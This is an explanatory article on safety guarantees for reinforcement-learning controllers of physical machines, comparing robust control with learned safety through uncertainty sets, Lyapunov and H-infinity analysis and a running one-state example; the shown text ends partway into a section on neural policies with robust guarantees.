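# Robust control and learned safety for reinforcement learning controllers

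## The safety problem and the two ways of attacking it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers for machines such as legged robots, drones and industrial compressors. Most of the trial and error usually happens in a simulator, where a robot can fall repeatedly without being damaged. But the simulator only approximates the machine, so a controller that stayed within its limits in simulation may exceed them on the real hardware.

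Two bodies of work address this problem. In robust control, a branch of control engineering, engineers bound the difference between the model and the machine and design the controller for the worst case within that bound. Learned safety uses training to make safety violations rare, for instance by adding constraints or varying the simulator, but it provides no worst-case proof.

### The control loop

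Both fields study the same loop, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write in discrete time steps k = 0, 1, 2, and so on:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

The state x(k) contains the quantities that determine what happens next, such as positions and speeds. The input u(k) is what the controller chooses, such as a motor torque. The disturbance w(k) is an outside influence, such as wind. A policy, or controller, is a rule u(k) = π(x(k)) that maps the measured state to an input. In current reinforcement learning, this rule is usually a neural network. Safety limits are bounds on states and inputs that must hold at every time step.

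Designers rarely know f exactly, so they work with a nominal model, which is a set of equations or a simulator that approximates the real system. The modelling error is the difference between the model's predictions and the system's actual behaviour. The uncertainty set contains all the modelling errors and disturbances that a robust design has to withstand.

A system with one state and one input, the running example from here on, has all of these parts:

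x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The nominal model has a = 1.1, but the true a can be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15. The disturbance satisfies |w| ≤ 0.05, and the safety limits are |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5. For example, x could be the tilt of a balancing machine, scaled so that the machine falls over just past 1.

Because a is greater than 1, the state grows if the controller does nothing. With u = 0, no disturbance and a starting state of 0.1, the nominal model (a = 1.1) passes the limit of 1 at step 25. With a = 1.15, it does so at step 17. Even from a starting state of zero, a constant disturbance of w = 0.05 gives x(k) = 0.5(1.1^k − 1) in the nominal model, which passes the limit at step 12, or at step 10 if a is 1.15. So the policy has to act, and it may have less time than the model predicts.

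### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

The designer chooses a reward r(x, u) that scores each state and input. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected value of the sum of γ^k·r(x(k), u(k)), where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The algorithm runs the current policy with some randomness in its inputs, records the results, and adjusts the network's weights so that inputs with high long-run reward become more likely. It does not need to know f. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gradient of the objective depends only on the policy's own probabilities and on the value of the inputs it picked. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate that value.

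Most comparisons use one or both of two such algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO learns only from data that the current policy has just collected. Its objective, set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to change the probability of an input by more than a small fraction in one update. SAC stores and reuses old experience, and it adds a bonus for randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) calls them the two most established algorithms for controlling industrial air compressors. Neither is consistently better. SAC outperformed PPO in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), but in the compressor study PPO converged quickly and SAC failed to converge reliably even after some tuning.

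The objective contains no safety limit unless the designer adds one. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". In the running example, suppose the reward rises with x up to the limit, as it would for a machine that earns more the harder it runs. The best policy for the undisturbed nominal model pushes the state to 1 and holds it there with u = −0.1. On a real system with a = 1.15 and w = 0.05, the next state is 1.15 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.10, above the limit of 1. More training on the same simulator would not fix this, because the policy is already optimal there.

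### Three meanings of "safe"

Calling a policy safe can mean three quite different things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) arranges them as levels, from encouraging safety to guaranteeing it.

- **Expected-cost safety** keeps the average amount of violation below a budget. If c is 1 at every step outside the limits and 0 otherwise, the requirement is E[Σ c(x(k), u(k))] ≤ d. Constrained training methods usually aim at this.
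- **Probabilistic safety** makes violation unlikely: the probability that the state stays within its limits for the whole run must be at least 1 − δ.
- **Robust safety** allows no violation at any step, for any modelling error and disturbance in the uncertainty set. In the running example, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5 must hold for every a from 1.05 to 1.15 and every sequence of disturbances up to 0.05.

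Policies with the same expected cost can have very different probabilities of violating the limits. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps and the budget allows an average of one violating step per run. A policy that violates the limits for one step in every run meets this budget, and so does one that stays within them in 99 of every 100 runs but violates them at every step of the other. The probability of a violation in a given run is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second.

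*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) works out the exact relation between the probability of at least one violation and the expected number of violations. The probability can never exceed the expected number, so a budget of 0.01 violating steps per run keeps the probability at or below 1%. But a policy can meet the 1% requirement without meeting the budget. The policy with one terrible run in a hundred does so, and exceeds the budget a hundredfold. Discounting, which most training uses, loosens the link further. By the paper's formula, a nominal 1% limit on a 100-step run becomes about 1.7% with a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting still worked better in the paper's experiments, and the paper gives the tighter budget that restores the original limit.

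Brunke and colleagues set the required probability of safety for each time step separately, while Mestres and colleagues set it for the whole run. The difference matters because a policy that is safe with probability 99% at each step gets through 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time, if the steps are independent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a stricter version of the budget, in which the accumulated cost must stay under the threshold with probability one. This rules out very bad runs, but a threshold above zero still permits some violation in every run.

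Robust safety is the strongest of these guarantees inside the uncertainty set, but it holds only there. For example, the proof no longer applies if the true a is 1.2. Robust safety is also impossible to guarantee in the running example if w follows a normal distribution, because there is always some probability of a gust too large for an input of at most 0.5 to counteract.

### Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

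A robust safety guarantee must hold for infinitely many disturbance sequences over an unlimited time, so no amount of simulation can establish it. Control theorists use two techniques that reduce the problem to checking a single step.

A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing at every step under the chosen policy. If such a function exists, the state must approach the target. In the running example, the policy u = −0.5x gives the loop x(k+1) = (a − 0.5)x(k) + w(k), and we can use V(x) = x². Without disturbance, each step multiplies V by 0.36 under the nominal model and by about 0.42 when a = 1.15, so the same function proves stability for every a in the range. With disturbance, the state approaches the band |x| ≤ 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14, instead of settling at zero.

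Stability concerns where the state ends up, so a stable system can still hit a wall on the way to its target. The relevant idea for limits is the invariant set, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. Schoellig and colleagues point out that some permitted states lead to a violation that no input can prevent, so being within the limits now is not enough. Suppose the motor in the running example could supply only |u| ≤ 0.1. From x = 1, with a = 1.15 and w = 0.05, the best available input still gives a next state of 1.10. In the worst case, a policy could keep the system safe only from states with |x| ≤ 1/3.

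With the actual input limit of 0.5, the policy u = −0.5x respects the limit whenever |x| ≤ 1, and it moves any such state to one of size at most 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore invariant for every allowed a and w, which proves robust safety.

Finding a Lyapunov function is seldom this easy. Vernade and colleagues stress that there is no general recipe and that constructing one takes skill and experience. There is no one-line check for a neural policy on a machine with dozens of states. They also describe an exception. For a linear system with known dynamics and a quadratic cost, the optimal remaining cost, as a function of the state, is a Lyapunov function because it falls at each step by exactly the cost incurred at that step, so the optimal controller also makes the system stable.

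### Where robust control came from

By the late 1970s engineers knew that this kind of optimal controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, also had guaranteed stability margins. A stability margin measures how far the real loop can depart from the model before it becomes unstable. The regulator could tolerate an actuator with little more than half its modeled strength. But this guarantee required the controller to measure the entire state. In practice a controller often has only a few noisy sensor readings, so the standard remedy was to estimate the state with a Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for such noise, and feed the estimate to the regulator. This combination is called LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian.

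Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked which stability margins survive this step. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The proof is a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. Let the real actuator be m times as strong as the model assumes. Two coefficients of the polynomial that governs stability must both be positive, and this requires

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

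Here f = 2 + √(4 + q) grows with q, the weight the designer puts on state errors, and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) grows with σ, the disturbance intensity the designer assumes. When q = σ = 1, an actuator 6% too strong makes the loop unstable, and when q = σ = 10,000, an actuator 0.01% too strong does so. Engineers of the time often increased q and σ because they believed this made a design less sensitive.

The controller in the counterexample is optimal on average for its own model, but almost any error in that model can make it fail. A policy that is optimal in its simulator is optimal in the same limited sense. An optimal controller can still be robust, but Doyle showed that optimality does not guarantee this, and concluded that designers must test the stability margins of each design. H-infinity design, which emerged in the 1980s, optimises for the worst disturbance instead of a random one. The motive,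 according to the project description of Lund University's *statistical and adversarial learning in continuous system control*, was that statistical optimisation often coped badly with dynamics that the model left out.

### Certificates, benchmarks and a division of labour

Vernade and colleagues, who come from both fields, describe how researchers in each see their own work. Control engineers design for a physical plant. They put stability and constraint satisfaction first, often regard optimality as a luxury, and expect a valuable contribution to come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about the real closed loop. Reinforcement learning researchers are used to simulators that allow millions of interactions. They look for the best achievable reward, judge a method by its performance on shared benchmarks, and trust general methods that use a lot of computation more than hand-built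 structure.

Both approaches have weaknesses. Brunke and colleagues write that robust control is conservative because it guards against the worst case, and that it usually performs poorly as a result. In the running example with a reward for large x, a robust designer has to aim below 1 and gives up some reward on every calm day when a is 1.1. They add that classical robust control is largely confined to linear systems with a known error bound, which excludes much of what people now want robots to do. They also object that much of the work in reinforcement learning makes no explicit assumptions and states no constraints, which leaves little basis for a guarantee. Even the policy that fails completely in one run out of a hundred can have a high average score.

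*The driver and the engineer* (Bernat, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which Doyle co-wrote, argues for using both reinforcement learning and robust control. It compares them to the driver and the engineer in Formula One, who do very different jobs and are both indispensable. Reinforcement learning may drive the car, while robust control helps to design it, including the choice and placement of sensors and actuators, and to find out what is wrong when performance drops.

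Bernat and colleagues support this with a deliberately simple experiment. One input drives two states, and a parameter α sets how differently the states respond. At α = 0.02 the states behave almost identically, so the input can hardly control them separately. At α = 8 the system is highly unstable. In both cases the optimal controller has a control cost roughly ten times that at α = 0.6, where the system is easier to control. They tried a policy-gradient method that uses no model, and a method that first estimates a linear model from data and then computes the optimal controller for it. With enough data, both came close to the optimum. But a user of the model-free method who sees a high cost cannot tell whether the algorithm is performing badly or the system is hard to control, while a user of the model-based method can see from the estimated model that the system is close to uncontrollable.

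The model could also be misleading. At α = 0.02 and with little data, many of the computed controllers were unstable on the true system, and most of those had estimated costs below the true optimum, so they appeared to be better than the best possible controller.

The experiment is good evidence that a model helps with diagnosis and that a designer should not trust a model without some account of its error. It is weaker evidence for the division of labour as a whole, because Bernat and colleagues tested neither a neural policy nor a robust controller, and their system was linear with every state measured. They call the experiment a tentative early exploration.

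## Setting a bound on the modelling error

The misleading controllers in the experiment by Bernat and colleagues came from treating an estimated model as exact. A robust design instead attaches an uncertainty set to the model, and its guarantee holds only if that set contains the real system. The same proof gives robust safety if the error can never leave the set, but only a probabilistic guarantee if the error stays inside in, say, 95% of cases.

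In the running example, suppose the designer assumes that the next state differs from the nominal prediction by at most 0.10. The designer then aims at x = 0.90 instead of 1, using u = 0.9 − 1.1x, and the state stays between 0.80 and 1.00 as long as the assumption holds. But if the true a is 1.2, outside the assumed range, a disturbance of 0.05 takes the state from 0.90 to 1.04. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a bound of 0.10 and the actual error is 0.14.

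An overly large bound also causes problems. With a bound of 0.30, the designer would aim at 0.70 and lose reward on every run. With a bound above about 0.45, no policy could guarantee that the limits hold, whatever the starting state, because an input of at most 0.5 cannot counteract both the natural growth of the state and an error of that size.

### Forms of uncertainty set

The simplest bound is an interval for each uncertain parameter, such as 1.05 ≤ a ≤ 1.15. It accounts for the fact that an error in a has little effect when x is small. But it covers only the errors that a different value of a would produce, so it could not describe dry friction, for example, which opposes motion with a roughly constant force.

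An additive disturbance set covers more kinds of error, but less precisely. To use one in the running example, write the real system as the nominal model plus a single error term:

x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k) + d(k), with d(k) = (a − 1.1)·x(k) + w(k)

Since a differs from 1.1 by at most 0.05 and |x| ≤ 1, the parameter error contributes at most 0.05. The disturbance contributes up to another 0.05, so |d| ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Schoellig and colleagues describe the same step for any linear model, combining the possible errors in the model's coefficients with all permitted states and inputs and then adding the disturbance set. Errors in the effect of the input also add to the bound. For example, if the motor could be 10% stronger or weaker than modelled, the bound would grow by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 0.15.

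The lumped bound holds only while |x| ≤ 1. The design includes a proof by induction over time steps that the state stays in this range, so relying on the bound is not circular. Lumping does add conservatism, because near x = 0 the real error can barely exceed 0.05 but the lumped bound allows 0.10. Under the policy u = −0.5x, the lumped bound guarantees that the state settles within 0.25 of zero, while the parameter interval guarantees that it settles within 0.14.

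In many machines the error depends on how fast the input changes. A motor may follow slow commands almost perfectly and lag far behind fast ones. For a linear system, engineers capture this with the frequency response G(jω), which gives the amplification and delay of a sine wave of frequency ω. A frequency-dependent multiplicative error then has the form

G(jω) = G₀(jω)·(1 + W(jω)·Δ(jω)), with |Δ(jω)| ≤ 1

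Here G₀ is the nominal response, and the size of the weight W is the largest relative error at each frequency. Doyle's actuator, which is 6% too strong, has a multiplicative error of 0.06 at every frequency. Where the size of the weight exceeds 1, the real response might have the opposite sign to the model's, so a controller cannot safely rely on feedback at those frequencies.

*dkpy* (Adams, Dahdah and Forbes, 2025), which describes an open-source Python package for robust control, builds the weight in three steps. It computes the relative error of each response in a collection of variants of the system, finds the smallest weight that covers all of these errors at each frequency, and fits a stable transfer function that lies above those values. The paper demonstrates this on 40 variants of an aircraft's rudder and aileron actuators, whose responses spread further apart as the frequency rises.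 The fitted weight lies only slightly above the required values, but this was an easy test because the 40 variants were generated from a multiplicative error model.

### Estimating the set from data

For a linear model, the designer can fit the coefficients by least squares and put a confidence ellipsoid around them, a region that contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes that the real system has the fitted form and that the noise meets certain conditions, such as being independent from step to step and not having heavy tails. The data must also vary enough to determine every coefficient. If w in the running example is uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05, about five steps with |x| near 0.5 determine a to within ±0.05 at 95% confidence. With |x| near 0.05, the same precision takes about 500 steps, because an error in a then hardly affects the next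 state.

When the form of the error is unknown, a Gaussian process can estimate it as a function of the state and input. The designer chooses a kernel κ, which specifies how strongly the errors at two points should resemble each other. The method returns a predicted error and a variance, from which the designer draws an error band. At a state-input pair z, the variance is

κ(z, z) − K_zᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹K_z

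where K contains the kernel values between the recorded points, K_z those between the recorded points and z, and Σ is the noise covariance. The band widens away from the data, as it should. But the measured errors do not appear in the formula. They influence the band only through the choice of kernel settings, so a band with the wrong settings can stay narrow where the predictions are poor. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this by learning the height of a wavy road from noisy measurements with a gap in the middle. A well-tuned Gaussian process gives a wide band across the gap, while one with the wrong settings can be confidently wrong there.

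Conformal prediction bounds the modelling error without assumptions about the error's shape. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply it to robots that plan from camera images with a learned model. They set aside n recorded transitions, compute the model's prediction error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at position ⌈(n+1)(1 − δ)⌉, and a new error exceeds it with probability at most δ. To cover a run of T steps, they divide the allowed failure probability by T. A 100-step run with a 5% failure probability therefore allows 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 held-out transitions because the bound is infinite with fewer.

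The guarantee assumes that the errors in calibration and operation are exchangeable, meaning statistically interchangeable. A policy can break this assumption by visiting states or choosing inputs that differ from those in calibration. Nath and colleagues therefore keep the planned states inside a region fitted to the calibration data, and collect that data from randomised runs with varied starting states and goals. These steps make exchangeability more plausible but do not prove it.

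Reachset-conformant identification works with whole trajectories. The reachable set at step k contains every output that the model can produce at that step, given its uncertainty sets. A model is reachset-conformant if these sets contain every measured output. If conformance also holds beyond the recorded data, the real system cannot reach an unsafe output unless the model can. Ordinary fitting minimises the average error without bounding the largest one.

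The procedure in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adds uncertain terms to a nominal model and adjusts the size of their sets until the reachable sets contain all the measurements. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes an earlier approach that gradually enlarges additive sets until all the measurements fit. Because a very large set would also fit them, newer methods compute the smallest set that does. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021), for instance, minimises the size of the reachable set, summed over time and all test runs.

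*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) turns this search into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. In the paper's pendulum example, the five unknowns are the largest permitted deviations in starting angle, starting speed, torque, disturbance and sensor noise. The solution makes the reachable sets as small as possible while ensuring that some combination of permitted deviations reproduces each measurement.

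With 500 recorded pendulum trajectories, the probability that a new trajectory fits the model is at least 0.95, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising this bound to 0.98 takes about 1,160 trajectories. The bound applies to a whole trajectory, so there is no need to divide a failure probability among its steps. In simulation, only 5 of 2,400 identified models fell below a bound that allowed 1% of them, or 24, to do so.

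This guarantee assumes that the recorded and future trajectories are independent draws from the same distribution. Lützow and colleagues point out that if engineers choose the inputs to excite the system well, the probability applies to trajectories produced that way, not to normal operation. If the inputs excite the system too little, the recordings can understate the error. In the running example, if the state never went beyond 0.5 during recording, the largest observable error is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.075. A designer who trusted this number would aim at 0.925, and the worst case would then push the state to about 1.03.

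The computation can also be slow. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) timed reachset-conformant identification on a chain of masses, springs and dampers. The identification took just over two minutes with two measured outputs, 45 minutes with six, and more than two hours with ten.

### A margin that failed on trained policies

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated what happens when reinforcement learning produces a policy unlike the one that supplied the data. They used a barrier filter, a safety filter that checks each proposed input against a model, and needed a margin for modelling error. Their Koopman model describes the state by a long list of features chosen to evolve approximately linearly. They fitted it to simulated data from a trained policy with a little random noise added to its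 inputs, and set the margin to cover 95% of the errors on held-out data.

They aimed for a coverage of 0.95, meaning that the model error stays within the margin on 95% of time steps. They did not attempt a conformal guarantee for a whole run because, with several safety limits and many time steps, they had too little calibration data and the margin would have been infinite.

Coverage was between 0.94 and 0.96 on fresh runs of the data-collection policy. It was far lower on the trained policies, including 0.03 for one policy on the two-dimensional quadrotor. The table gives the coverage on the trained policies for models fitted with little noise and for models that Kushwaha and Biron later fitted with much more. Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a speed limit.

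| Task | Median, noise 0.02–0.05 | Median, noise 0.3 | Lowest, noise 0.02–0.05 | Lowest, noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, stabilisation | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 3D quadrotor, stabilisation | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

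With the low-noise models, coverage fell as a policy's inputs differed more from those the collection policy would have chosen in the same states. The rank correlation between coverage and this difference was −0.90 for stabilising the 2D quadrotor and −0.80 for the 3D one.

The cause is a classical problem called closed-loop identification. A policy computes its input from the state, so data collected while it runs contain little information about the effect of other inputs. Suppose the designer of the running example does not know the motor's strength b, and fits x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) to data from the policy u = −0.5x. The data determine only the combination a − 0.5b, which is 0.6. The true values a = 1.1 with b = 1 fit, but so do a = 1.6 with b = 2, and a = 0.35 with b = −0.5, where the motor pushes the wrong way. All three models make the same predictions on the collected data, so a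 margin of 0.05 covers every error there.

Suppose a trained policy holds the real system at x = 0.9 with u = −0.09. The model with a = 1.6 and b = 2 predicts a next state of 1.26, while the undisturbed system stays at 0.90. The error is 0.36, about seven times the margin. The designer could have seen this risk in a confidence ellipsoid for a and b, which would be extremely long in the direction that the data leave undetermined. The held-out errors would not have revealed it, because they come from the same policy as the training data.

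Random noise in the inputs helps separate their effect from that of the state, but Kushwaha and Biron added very little. Noise of 0.02, against a spread in the inputs of about 0.11, left only about 3% of the input variance independent of the state. The resulting model of the 3D quadrotor misestimated the effects of the four motors on vertical speed by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, with the last error giving the estimated effect the wrong sign.

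To confirm the cause, they changed one part of the procedure at a time for the two stabilisation tasks. They ran the policies without filters in these tests, so the coverage figures differ from those in the table.

They first raised the noise from 0.02 to 0.3. The error in the motor effects shrank to −0.1% on the 2D quadrotor and to between −25% and +12% on the 3D one. For the policies furthest from the collection policy, coverage rose from at most 0.04 to 0.18–0.96 in 2D, and from 0.17–0.52 to 0.83–0.98 in 3D. The margins on the 2D quadrotor became smaller, so the better coverage there did not come from extra caution.

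Next they kept the low-noise model and recalibrated only the margin, using data from a distant policy. This restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, and those for the altitude limits used up most or all of the correction the motors could provide. When they instead fitted a new model to the distant policy's own data, coverage on held-out runs of that policy was 0.96. The learning method could therefore represent the dynamics well enough once it had suitable data.

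The three tests together are strong evidence that weak excitation caused the failure on the quadrotors. Repeating the identification with two more random seeds gave median coverages between 0.88 and 0.99 on the quadrotors. But coverage was still poor for the most extreme policies, which drive the motors to their limits, and for the running robots. Kushwaha and Biron suspect that the features of their model do not capture the contact between foot and ground.

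For the running robots they therefore adjusted the margin during training. The margin rises after each step on which the error exceeds it and falls slightly otherwise, so that the error stays within the margin on about 95% of steps in the long run. With the adjusted margin, the robot exceeded the speed limit on 2.4% of steps on Walker and 0.0% on HalfCheetah, compared with 31.9% and 72.3% with a fixed margin. The adjustment controls only a long-run average, so it does not bound the risk in any single run.

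However, stronger noise also made the quadrotor more likely to lose control. In one run where it did, the yaw angle wrapped from one end of its scale to the other, and the recorded jump of 6.15 radians distorted the entire fit until Kushwaha and Biron treated the angle as continuous. All of these experiments were in simulation. On a real machine, random inputs of this size could break the safety limits, so an engineer would need a safe way to collect the data.

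### Checking a bound before relying on it

The most direct check is to measure coverage again on the states and inputs of the finished policy. Low coverage is a reason to distrust the bound, but it does not always lead to violations, because a large error can cause a violation only near a limit. For the SAC policies that Kushwaha and Biron trained with the filter, at most 3% of quadrotor steps were close enough to a limit for the margin to matter. The share was 69% on Walker and 99% on HalfCheetah, where the reward favours running as fast as the limit allows.

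The estimated coefficients are also worth checking. Anyone who knows the machine can spot a motor coefficient with the wrong sign, even when the prediction error on held-out data is tiny. If the margin grows several-fold after recalibration on a new policy, that also suggests a wrong model more than a noisy system.

Another sign is a prediction error that depends on the state or input. Pure noise doesn't depend on either, so a better model could remove part of such an error, and the designer would not have to guard against that part. Schulte and colleagues test for this by measuring the statistical dependence between each error and the state and input just before it. To estimate how much dependence could arise by chance, they pair the errors from one trajectory with the states and inputs from another. For a cart balancing a pole, the test gave 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the only error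 was random noise, and 0.98 when the model left out friction and an uneven track. Like held-out errors, the test cannot reveal errors that appear only under other inputs if the data come from a single policy with little noise.

Even a correct bound may be too large for the actuators. Before training, Kushwaha and Biron compute an authority ratio for each safety limit. The ratio is half the difference between the largest and smallest changes the input can make to the distance from the limit in one step, divided by the margin. In the running example, the input can move the state by up to 0.5 in either direction and the margin is 0.10, so the ratio is 5. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning that the margin uses up much of what the actuator can do. On the quadrotors, recalibrating the margins lowered the ratios for the altitude limits to 0.71 and 1.9.

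The threshold of 2 is only a rule of thumb. On two navigation tasks with a simulated robot, the median ratios were 1.38 and 0.91, so both triggered the warning. The filter still worked on the first task, in which the robot circles inside a square. It failed on the second, in which the robot runs along a corridor and has to turn before it can push away from a wall. A filter that looks one step ahead cannot plan that sequence. A larger margin did not help, because it required a correction that the robot could not make in a single step.

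## Worst-case feedback gains and neural policies that inherit their guarantee

A designer who has a bound on the modelling error needs a policy that works for every error within that bound. If the policy has the linear form u = Kx, with a fixed gain K, control engineers can often compute it together with a proof of stability. But a fixed gain may perform poorly in ordinary conditions, so researchers have sought to give neural policies the same kind of proof. Some correct the network's output at every step so that the linear policy's proof still applies. Others train the network and then test whether the control loop containing it is stable.

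### The H-infinity norm

Under the policy u = −0.6x, the nominal running example becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k). A constant disturbance of 0.05 moves the state to 0.10, where it stays because 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.10. The loop therefore amplifies this disturbance by a factor of 2. If the disturbance instead alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, successive disturbances partly cancel, and the state settles into swings of about 0.033 either way, an amplification of about 0.67.

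The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification that any disturbance can produce. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) defines it as the largest ratio ‖y‖/‖w‖, where w is the disturbance, y contains the quantities that the designer wants to keep small, and the size ‖·‖ of a signal is the square root of its summed squares over time. In the running example, y is x and the norm is 2.

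A short calculation proves that no disturbance can exceed this factor. With V(x) = 2x²,

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) = 4w(k)² − x(k)² − ½(x(k) − 2w(k))²

The last term can only lower V, so V rises by at most 4w² − x² in each step. V is never negative, and it starts at zero if x does. Summing over the run therefore gives Σx² ≤ 4Σw², which is an amplification of at most 2. Control theorists call V a storage function. It works like a Lyapunov function, except that the disturbance can increase it.

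For a linear system, the norm is also the peak of the frequency response, so an engineer could estimate it by trying sine waves of many frequencies, but this can miss the peak of a sharp resonance. Bernharsson and Åström's *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane* gives an example in which a sweep over 400 frequencies finds a peak of 43.53 while the true norm is 50.25. An engineer who relied on the sweep would overestimate the tolerable modelling error by about 15%. Software instead tests whether the norm is below a trial value, then repeats the test with new values to narrow the range that contains the norm. One such test searches for a quadratic V like the one above.

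### The small-gain condition

The norm determines how much modelling error the loop can tolerate. If the true a differs from 1.1 by δ, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + δ·x(k) + w(k)

The term δx acts like a disturbance that the state produces. It is |δ| times as large as the state, and the loop amplifies it by a factor of at most 2, so each pass around the loop multiplies its effect by at most 2|δ|. If 2|δ| is below 1, the effect shrinks on every pass and the loop is stable. The policy therefore tolerates any parameter error below 0.5, ten times the assumed error of 0.05.

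The small-gain condition requires the loop gain times the error's gain to be less than 1. The relevant loop gain depends on where the error enters. An error in the motor's strength acts through u, which is 0.6 times as large as the state, so the loop gain is 1.2 and the policy tolerates a motor up to 83% weaker or stronger than modelled. If the error grows with frequency, the product must stay below 1 at each frequency. The policy can respond strongly to slow changes, where the model is accurate, but must respond weakly to fast ones.

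If the designer knows only the size of the error, the small-gain condition cannot be relaxed. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, proves this by constructing a destabilising error for any loop that fails the condition. In the running example, this error is δ = 0.5, which gives x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k), and a constant disturbance then makes the state grow without limit. The lecture recommends testing the constructed error in a nonlinear simulation, which works just as well for a neural policy. When the designer knows more about the error, the condition can be stricter than necessary. If a is constant, it could fall as low as −0.4 before this loop became unstable, but the small-gain condition guarantees stability only down to 0.6.

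A stability margin does not enforce hard limits. At x = 1, the policy u = −0.6x requires an input of −0.6, but the motor in the running example can supply only −0.5. If a = 1.55, which the small-gain condition permits, each step would multiply the state by 0.95 with an unlimited motor, but with the real motor the state goes from 1 to 1.05, then to 1.13, and keeps growing. The real motor is strong enough for the actual range of a, up to 1.15, but the designer has to establish that separately. The limit |x| ≤ 1 also needs its own check, because the norm bounds the sum of the squared state over a whole run, not its largest value.

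### Several errors at once

Errors that are harmless separately can destabilize the loop when they occur together. The loop stays stable with a = 1.55 and a perfect motor, and with a = 1.1 and a motor at half strength. With a = 1.55 and a motor at half strength, the state grows by 25% per step even without disturbances.

An engineer can cover such combinations by treating all the errors as one large unknown block and applying the small-gain condition to it. But according to the course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, this is far stricter than necessary, because the block includes interactions between the errors that cannot occur. Suppose a signal grows by a factor of 10 going from one uncertain component to another and shrinks by a factor of 10 on the way back. These gains cancel over a full circuit (10 × 0.1 = 1), leaving only the product of the two errors, so the loop is stable as long as both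 errors are below 1. The small-gain condition uses the largest gain, 10, and permits only errors below 0.1.

The structured singular value, written μ, removes this excess caution. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest destabilising error that has the correct structure, so it equals 1 in this example instead of 10. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) applies it to margins for several actuators at once, and to a vibrating structure whose frequency and damping are uncertain.

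### Designing for the worst disturbance

So far the policy was given, but methods also exist to compute the controller that minimises the H-infinity norm of a chosen response, as *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty*, an online course text, explains. In the running example, u = −1.1x reduces the amplification from disturbance to state to 1, the lowest possible value, but at x = 1 it requires more than twice the available input. Designers therefore usually include the input among the quantities to keep small.

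Lee and Lee describe H-infinity design as a game in which the controller acts to lower a cost and an adversary chooses the disturbance to raise it. For linear systems with quadratic costs, a matrix equation called a Riccati equation gives the solution. The corresponding equation for nonlinear systems is extremely hard to solve, so Lee and Lee train one neural network to control a quadrotor and another to disturb it. This bounds amplification only for the disturbances the second network has learned to generate. The trained policy has no worst-case guarantee, because a different disturbance could be worse.

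*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds a Lyapunov condition to this kind of training. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the trained policy recovered from pushes four to six times as strong as the largest control input. The other methods, including two controllers that had a full model of the system, almost always failed. But the condition concerns the average change in the Lyapunov function over the visited states, and training only approximates it from samples. The function could still rise in some states, so the result is encouraging evidence of robustness but weaker than a worst-case proof.

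### Linear matrix inequalities and robust LQR

For a worst-case proof, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, start from a model called a norm-bounded linear differential inclusion. It describes the rate of change of the state in continuous time:

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖

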